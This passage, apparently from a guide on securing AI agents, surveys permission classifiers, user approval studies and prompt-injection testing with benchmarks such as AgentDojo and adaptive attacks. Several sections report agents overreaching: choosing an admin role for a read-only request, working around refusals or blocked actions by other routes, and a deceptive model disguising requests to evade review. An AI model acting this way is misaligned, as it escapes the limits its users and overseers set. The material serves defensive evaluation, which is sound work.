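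A model can correctly predict what data a person would share and still make a bad decision, because people overshare. When participants wrongly believed that a task required certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model that copies their choices will repeat this mistake. The study used imagined situations and covered only access to data, so it gives little evidence about payments or deletions.

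### Flexibility and shared weaknesses

The main advantage of these checks is that they can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic reports an internal incident in which a user asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role did not match the request.

The disadvantage is that nobody can work out in advance what a learned check will decide. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested such checks on 40 scenarios in which the same operation is allowed in some circumstances and forbidden in others. The checks handled between 0 and 34 of the scenarios correctly throughout, depending on how they were set up. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the counts are not general error rates. A firm should still test the exact configuration it plans to use, and retest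 it whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

The classifier may also share the agent's weaknesses. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had named as the classifier. A model that treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history when acting as the agent may do the same when acting as the classifier. Removing the agent's explanations keeps them from influencing the classifier, but the two can still make the same mistake.

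Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles still helps, because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. PromptArmor's results support this for prompt injection, since GPT-4.1 was much better at detecting attacks as a guard than at resisting them as an agent. For overreach, neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues compared a judge based on the agent's own model with one based on a different model, so it is unknown how much sharing a model weakens the judge. A model that deliberately hides its aims could also evade review by making a harmful request look innocent or by staying inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

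The firm can limit the damage from all these errors by also applying its fixed rules, so that the classifier can refuse an action the rules allow but can't permit one they forbid. The rules don't help when the agent tries to delete last year's Acme emails, because the firm has no rule about them. If the mailbox has no backup, asking the bookkeeper is safer than relying on the classifier's prediction.

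## Asking the user

An agent that asks the bookkeeper before deleting old emails is safer than one that relies on a classifier, but only if the bookkeeper reads the question and understands what a "yes" will permit. Most agents depend on users to do this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while they work, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules.

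### One action, one plan or one rule

An agent can ask about each action, about its plan for a task, or in advance about a whole kind of action.

| Form of approval | What the bookkeeper decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Whether to pay Acme $1,240 now, and then whether to email the receipt | With many questions, the bookkeeper may stop reading them |
| A plan | Whether the agent may find this week's Acme invoice, pay it once and email the receipt | Nobody knows the amount yet |
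| A standing rule | Whether the agent may pay approved suppliers up to $2,000 without asking | The rule also covers payments that nobody requested |

Approving each action quickly becomes tedious. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried asking less often, placing checkpoints by weighing the time users spend checking against the time they lose redoing work after an error. Of 48 people who supervised agents and corrected their mistakes, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study covered ordinary errors, not attacks, and a check at the end would come too late to stop a payment.

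Approving a plan protects the user only if software enforces it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A scientist first approves the samples the agent may use, the objective, the budget and the method. Software then checks every submission against these limits without asking the scientist again.

Sometimes the agent has to look around before it can plan. For such tasks, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the user first authorise limited exploration and then decide separately on any wider access. The bookkeeper could let the agent read Acme's invoice, then decide whether to approve the payment after seeing the amount.

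Users seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

Standing rules save users the most effort but are often very broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% had rules allowing any command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

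An agent can also combine these methods. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

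### What 1,053 testers approved

*Approval fatigue* means that people get so many requests that they approve them without reading them properly. Some people turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the agent acted with automatic approval.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not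 run in either case.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
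| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the two would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone. The classifier also stopped 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped. If their decisions had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

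Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who approve quickly.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a real database might read more carefully. Each session also contained only one dangerous command, which was obvious. The 89% therefore does not apply to ambiguous requests. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most unauthorised actions on such requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

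### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

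These percentages cannot show which mode is safer, because they leave out unflagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious incidents. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the incidents, the percentages would be 6/95 = 6.3% and 6/250 = 2.4%, even though the risk was the same.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting incidents across all sessions would give a fairer comparison.

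### When users write the rules

People might make better decisions if they set limits before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

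The first group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44 people) | Wrote own rules (35 people) |
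|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

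The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. All the private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without preventing useful work. But participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for these actions.

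In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. A reviewer can therefore detect every overreach and still fail to prevent some of them if the user makes the final decision. This is a problem for systems such as SIEVE and PRUDENTIA, whose tests assumed that users decide well.

Yan's results do not establish that writing rules makes people less careful. The third group received prompts only for actions that their own rules sent back to them, which may partly explain their higher approval rate. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to that group, but the gap between the third and first groups was 25.0 points among participants recruited earlier. The actions were simulated, so nobody risked their own money or data.

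Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a firm should not treat users' confidence as evidence of safety. Yan suggests previewing which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user. After a user has approved several messages to one recipient, an agent could also propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to that recipient.

### How software practitioners decide

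Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents, then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited more widely. Of the 107 who were asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

They also described what they would and wouldn't allow:

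- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access.
- 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task.
- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 56.1% would never give it full administrative access to a machine.

These are self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may not match what practitioners do at work. If nearly half of people read requests carefully, one might expect Anthropic's testers to have stopped far more dangerous commands than they did, although the two studies involved different people and tasks.

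Interviewees sometimes approved requests because they were tired or had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A model that learns from past choices, like the one Wu and colleagues built for data sharing, could permanently allow requests that a user had repeatedly approved only because they were tired.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using a different method. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still complying with the earlier refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may want to block access to that file only, or to block any action that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting the user specify which.

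### Twenty-one permission systems

Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the number of questions put to users. For their University of Washington review, Michael and Roesner started with 30 proposals and kept the 21 that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They classified each by how the user states a policy, how the system derives its internal rules, and how it enforces them. Some systems use more than one method.

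| Step | Methods, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language (6); fixed choices such as "always" or "never" (5); security labels (3); structured rules (2); the user's own code (1); no way for the user to state one (5) |
| Deriving the internal rules | Uses the user's policy exactly (9); a model predicts the rules from the request or context (7); a model translates the user's policy (4); ordinary code translates it (2); no translation (1) |
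| Enforcing them | Ordinary code (12); the user decides (3); a model judges compliance (3); a model writes checking code for each request or task (3); a model writes it once from the policy (1); outside tools enforce them (1); relies on the agent to comply (1) |

Six of the systems have no stated threat model. Ten are designed for a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or is misled by prompt injection, and six treat outside tools as possible attackers. Only one, GAAP, guards against the company that provides the agent. Twelve systems try to prevent unauthorised actions in general, while three address only data leaks. Michael and Roesner found only one system, GuardAgent, that addresses malicious users of a shared agent, which was the threat behind the Instagram account takeovers.

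Twelve systems require little effort from users, 11 define their policies formally, and 12 enforce them deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully combines all three, although they think one could. The aims conflict in practice. Plain language is easy for users, but a model usually has to turn it into rules and may misunderstand it. Formal labels and rule languages are more precise but harder to use. Asking the user to decide avoids relying on a model, but users then have to answer prompts again.

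Michael and Roesner consider *AC4A* (2026) and PRUDENTIA the closest to combining all three. AC4A lets a user request access in plain language, such as permission to read July's calendar, and review the permission a model drafts. But it has no formal definition of its policies, and its enforcement depends on code from outside developers that may use a model. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and deterministic enforcement, but Michael and Roesner think it asks the user too often.

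Their own classification includes a possible exception. They list FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, as accepting plain language, having a formal basis and enforcing its rules deterministically. However, a model translates the user's words into FORGE's policy, so FORGE could reliably enforce a rule the user did not intend.

### Revoking permissions and seeing what applies

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two turn a user's answers into lasting rules but give the user no way to undo them. Even deleting a permission may not remove the access it granted. In AC4A, for example, a second permission can cover the same calendar entries, and the user has to notice the overlap.

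Michael and Roesner found similar gaps in the commercial agents they tested:

| Agent | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude | With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Users could not revoke access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept that access when reopened |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked about every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance |
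| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could not set permissions for its remote browser |
| Codex | Users could turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once |

They reproduced Claude's unrequested approval at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user could not insist on being asked. These companies may have changed their products since, but a firm should check that a setting such as "ask before paying" makes the agent ask, and that the agent loses access after staff revoke a permission.

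### A useful approval request for the invoice

A permission prompt is little use if it shows a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found this problem in 31 of its 290 reports. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information a request to the user should include. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Planted text makes the agent also copy the individual invoice rows into the file. The final request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

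Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
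| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may do worse at work, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

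For the invoice, the runtime could show the bookkeeper this request before making the payment:

| Item | What the bookkeeper would see |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Pay the invoice Acme sent this week and file the receipt" |
| Proposed action | One payment of $1,240 to Acme, with the full account number |
| Source of the amount | Invoice 1047, with the total highlighted and a link to the original attachment |
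| Completed checks | The account is on the firm's list, and the bank has no earlier payment for this invoice |
| Not checked | Whether Acme's invoice is genuine and the amount is what the firm owes |
| If this is wrong | The agent cannot take the money back |
| Choices | Pay once; refuse this payment; refuse all payments for this task |

The runtime should take these details from the tool call, the mail server and the bank, not from the agent's explanation, which could repeat an attacker's claims. If the amount or account changes after the bookkeeper approves, the runtime should ask for approval again. The request has no "always allow" button, because approving this invoice is no reason to approve the next one.

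The link to the attachment lets the bookkeeper spot a misread total. The automatic checks would miss an altered invoice, but the bookkeeper might notice it by remembering what the firm ordered and the agreed price. The agent doesn't need to ask separately before emailing the receipt, since the mail server already limits it to the accounts mailbox.

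## Testing the security of the whole agent

Security controls that work well separately can still interfere with each other or miss the same attacks. Suppose the firm has given the invoice agent accounts with limited permissions, payment rules, a filter for incoming mail and a check on the invoice total. If the filter deletes "Please pay $1,240" from Acme's invoice, the check has no total to compare and blocks a legitimate payment. The firm therefore needs to test the complete agent, using a copy of the mailbox and a simulated bank.

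### A test procedure

1. *Fix the threat model.* The testers write down where the attacker can plant text, what the attacker knows about the agent, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what the attacker learns from each one. Here, the attacker could be an outsider who can send any number of emails but only finds out whether money arrives.
2. *Choose the tasks and attacks.* Every row of the firm's threat table needs at least one case. Overreach and honest mistakes need a separate count.
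3. *Test the fixed limits with a script.* An ordinary program should try to pay a stranger, email an outside address and edit the list of payees. If the testers rely on the model to try these things, a well-behaved model can hide a broken rule.
4. *Run the agent without defences.* The testers measure utility without attack, utility under attack, and the attack success rate.
5. *Add the defences.* The testers run each layer alone, then all the layers together, then the full set with one layer removed at a time. The tasks, attacks and model version stay the same.
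6. *Report cost and delay.* This includes running time, model calls, money spent and questions put to the user.

The fifth step shows whether two layers catch different attacks. Suppose the firm makes 200 attack attempts, with these invented results:

| Defences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Input filter only | 12 |
| Payee rule only | 10 |
| Both | 8 |

Of the 80 attacks that work on the undefended agent, the filter lets through 15% and the payee rule lets through 12.5%. If their misses were independent, only about 1.5 attacks would pass both (80 × 0.15 × 0.125). Eight actually do, so the two layers mostly miss the same attacks. These might be altered invoices from approved suppliers, which neither layer can catch. A better filter would not help much with those, but checking invoices against the firm's purchase orders might.

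### Why blocking everything scores perfectly

An agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also can't complete any task that requires a tool, such as paying Acme. No useful agent could score higher than this one on a test that measures only security.

Real defences can have a milder form of the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight defences, some that control the agent's actions refused so early that the agent could not do complex work. Some defences also cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent.

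Test designers can expose excessive blocking by including harmless cases. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, has 35 samples with planted instructions and ten harmless ones. An agent that treats every file as an attack would do well on the 35 but badly on the other ten. In the results published in April 2026, no model raised a false alarm on the harmless samples.

### How AgentDojo builds and scores its cases

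In AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, each simulated application has a *state*, such as the messages in a mailbox or the balance of an account, and tools that read or change it. Placeholders mark places in the state where an attacker could realistically write, such as the body of an email.

A user task consists of a request, a list of tool calls that would complete it, and a function that checks the result. The list of calls lets testers put the attack in material that the agent will read. The checking function compares the state before and after the run, and can examine the agent's reply. An attacker's goal has the same parts, but its function checks whether the attack succeeded.

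Pairing the tasks with the goals in each application gives the 629 cases:

| Application | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions are larger, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations, so results from different versions are not directly comparable. The paper also describes a baseline in which testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, a failed attack is not evidence that a defence works.

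AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's entire goal. One such goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of these, which AgentDojo counted as a failed attack. A firm would regard either action as a security incident, so its own tests should count partial success too.

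### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

AgentDojo comes with a few standard attack texts. A developer can tune a defence until it blocks those texts, perhaps by detecting a phrase they share, but an attacker can choose other words. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* similarly notes that a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones.

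In an *adaptive* test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The best-known example is *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate was 96% for Meta-SecAlign, the trained model that had the best balance of security and utility on AgentDyn.

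Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *AutoDojo*. Their program starts with known attacks and revises them over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. It has no information about which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. They tested ten defences and five main models on applications from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected text from tool results.

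| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. CaMeL protected the agent best overall but reduced its utility the most on four of the five models. Against weak defences, the program that generated the adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, because it had to produce a text that differed from all its starting examples. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the more successful one.

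The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a defence that did nothing would appear to work on that agent.

### Vague requests are harder to protect

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside material:

- In *fully specified* tasks, the request contains the action and all its details, such as a new postal address to save.
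- In *parameter-open* tasks, the request names the action, but the agent has to find some details elsewhere. Paying a bill stored in a file is an example, and so is the invoice task.
- In *action-open* tasks, the agent has to find out what to do from outside material, such as a to-do list on a web page.

Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified ones. Filters did not remove this difference. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. When the user has asked the agent to follow a list, an attacker can add an ordinary-looking item to it, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may not flag that item.

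Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% in all three categories. Progent and DRIFT did so partly because they often permit only read-only tools when a request does not name an action. This blocks the attacker's payment, but it would also block a legitimate payment on the user's list. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of its result would be useful.

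A single average can therefore mislead a firm whose staff write vague requests. The firm should test the agent with real requests from its own staff and report the results for each category.

### Stronger attackers find more weaknesses

By autumn 2026, known attacks had almost stopped working on Google's Gemini models and some Claude models. When testers replayed attacks from a public competition in which people try to make agents follow planted instructions, fewer than 1% succeeded against these models.

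In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make a harmless but unrelated tool call. For example, an agent that is booking a tutoring session might record someone's health measurements. Harmless goals separate the ability to ignore planted instructions from the ability to recognise harm, which other tests mix together. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but still follow a planted instruction that looks innocent.

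Gemini 4 Argon then ran a team of AI agents that searched for attacks that worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

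When three weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 attempts. A test with only those attackers would have made the agent look perfectly secure. Such a result can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers will get better models.

These figures describe the models alone. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's other defences against prompt injection, and the scenarios had no payment limits or approval requests. The attackers also had far more attempts than most outsiders could make unnoticed. The results are a good reason not to rely on the model as the only defence, but they do not measure how often a well-protected agent would fail.

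### An adaptive test of a control outside the model

Controls outside the model have had fewer adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a procedure for such tests. The attacker knows the policy and can revise the attack, but cannot change the model or the code that enforces the policy. The testers measure how often attacks succeed, the agent's utility compared with an undefended agent, how often the agent asks the user, and the extra work the defence requires.

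They applied part of this procedure to Progent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. They repeated the whole test three times.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

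Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But with Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Progent's developers had reported almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o. In this test, the small model also wrote Progent's rules, which may explain some of the difference.

In the office application, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the planted text had reached the model and that the model could achieve three of the six goals when asked directly. The model had not acted on the planted text. The application therefore provided no evidence about Progent, but its results still lowered the average attack success rate in all three columns.

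The three runs gave similar results, which suggests that the test is repeatable, but the results may not apply to other attacks or models. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack and acknowledge that it may have been weak. Their work has not been peer reviewed, and their company develops security tools based on the same approach. The study is mildly encouraging for controls outside the model, but the results could be different against a much stronger attacker.

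### What restrictions cost: "Permission Denied"

Security tests usually measure utility in a simulated office, where the agent needs only a few tools. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much ordinary company restrictions hinder coding agents. They gave 12 agents the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and ran each task three times at three levels:

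- *Open*: the agent has full administrative rights, internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- *Ordinary user*: the agent loses its administrative rights.
- *Strict*: the agent can also reach only approved internet addresses and write only to a few folders, and it has no way to regain its rights.

The operating system and a network proxy enforced the limits. Before each run, a script tried forbidden actions, attempted to bypass the limits, and confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If any check failed, the researchers discarded the run.

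Under the strict policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but the effects varied widely:

| Agent's model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Cost per task understates the expense when the success rate falls, because the firm also pays for failed attempts. Under the open policy, Grok 4.5 completed 82.0% of the tasks for $46.20, or about $0.63 per completed task. Under the strict policy, it completed 74.9% for $123.49, or about $1.85 per completed task.

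Much of the extra cost came from agents looking for other ways to do the work. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost always because the agent found a workaround, such as compiling a tool it could not download. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Across all the agents, the extra failures were mostly timeouts and wrong answers, and agents rarely gave up early.

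The researchers also found that seven of the 89 tasks required something the strict policy forbids, so no agent could complete them. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. If the average included the impossible seven, a reader might blame the agents for failures that the policy made unavoidable.

Some of the benchmark's checks were also wrong. In one task, agents built the right tool in a permitted folder, but the check looked only in the tool's usual location. Correcting the check raised the measured success rate from 0% to 80.6%.

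*Permission Denied* measures only the drawbacks of restrictions, not whether they stop attacks. A firm should test both under the limits it plans to use. It should also examine any workarounds the agent finds, since an agent that reaches a blocked result by another route may be exceeding its authority.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code and Codex and published the results in August 2026. The test covered the latest public versions as of 17 July. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen login details.

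| Model | Permission setting | Attack success rate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access, with no review | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

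The second row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero in the first row is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence that the classifier stops them. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced the number of successful attacks by about 69%.

### How much zero successes prove

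Even a system with a real weakness can pass every attempt by luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which gives the same figure.

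However, the ten runs of a scenario share the same task and planted text. If a model resists that text once, it will probably resist it again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs have the same result, the test contains only 72 independent observations, and the bound rises to 4.1%.

The truth may lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of observations is

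*n*ₑ = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is about 131, and the bound is about 2.3%. When no attempt succeeds, ρ cannot be estimated from the results, so a cautious reader should use the bound of about 4%.

Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, suggest that the correlation between attempts can be large. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had been independent with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so some targets evidently resisted many attempts in a row.

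The formula also applies to false alarms. If CodeIPI's ten harmless samples are treated as independent observations, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 26%. A model that wrongly flags one harmless file in four could therefore still have raised no false alarms on these samples.

These bounds cover only chance. They assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and several features of the Trajectory Labs evaluation limit how far its results apply:

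- Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. The newer models faced attacks that nobody had adapted to them or to their permission checks.
- Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. The test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models.
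- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning level and the Claude models at a high one, so the settings were not identical.
- OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 5.83% applies to the earlier version.

Later that month, according to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode. His report is consistent with the evaluation, because finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios does not rule out successful attacks in others.

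### A checklist for reading a security claim

- *Who ran the test, and who paid for it?* A vendor can commission a sound test, but it should not have access to the attacks beforehand or choose which results to publish.
- *What exactly did they test?* Look for the model, the software version, the permission setting and any safeguards that the testers switched off. Check whether the product has changed since.
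- *What could the attacker do?* The report should state where the attacker could plant text, what the attacker knew, and what feedback each attempt gave.
- *Did the attacker adapt to this defence?* Attacks developed against another model or an undefended agent are a weaker test.
- *How many attempts and how many kinds of attack were there?* Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, recommend reporting both. They cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker searched freely, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one kind of attack.
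- *How did the agent do without the defence?* If few attacks worked to begin with, the test says little about the defence.
- *How much legitimate work did the agent complete?* The tasks should include some in which the agent has to act on what it reads.
- *What counted as a successful attack?* Check how the testers treated partial success, false statements in the agent's reply, and harm that used only permitted actions.
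- *How many separate scenarios were there?* Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but adds little information about others.
- *What did the protection cost?* Look for the delay, the cost per completed task, and the number of questions put to the user.
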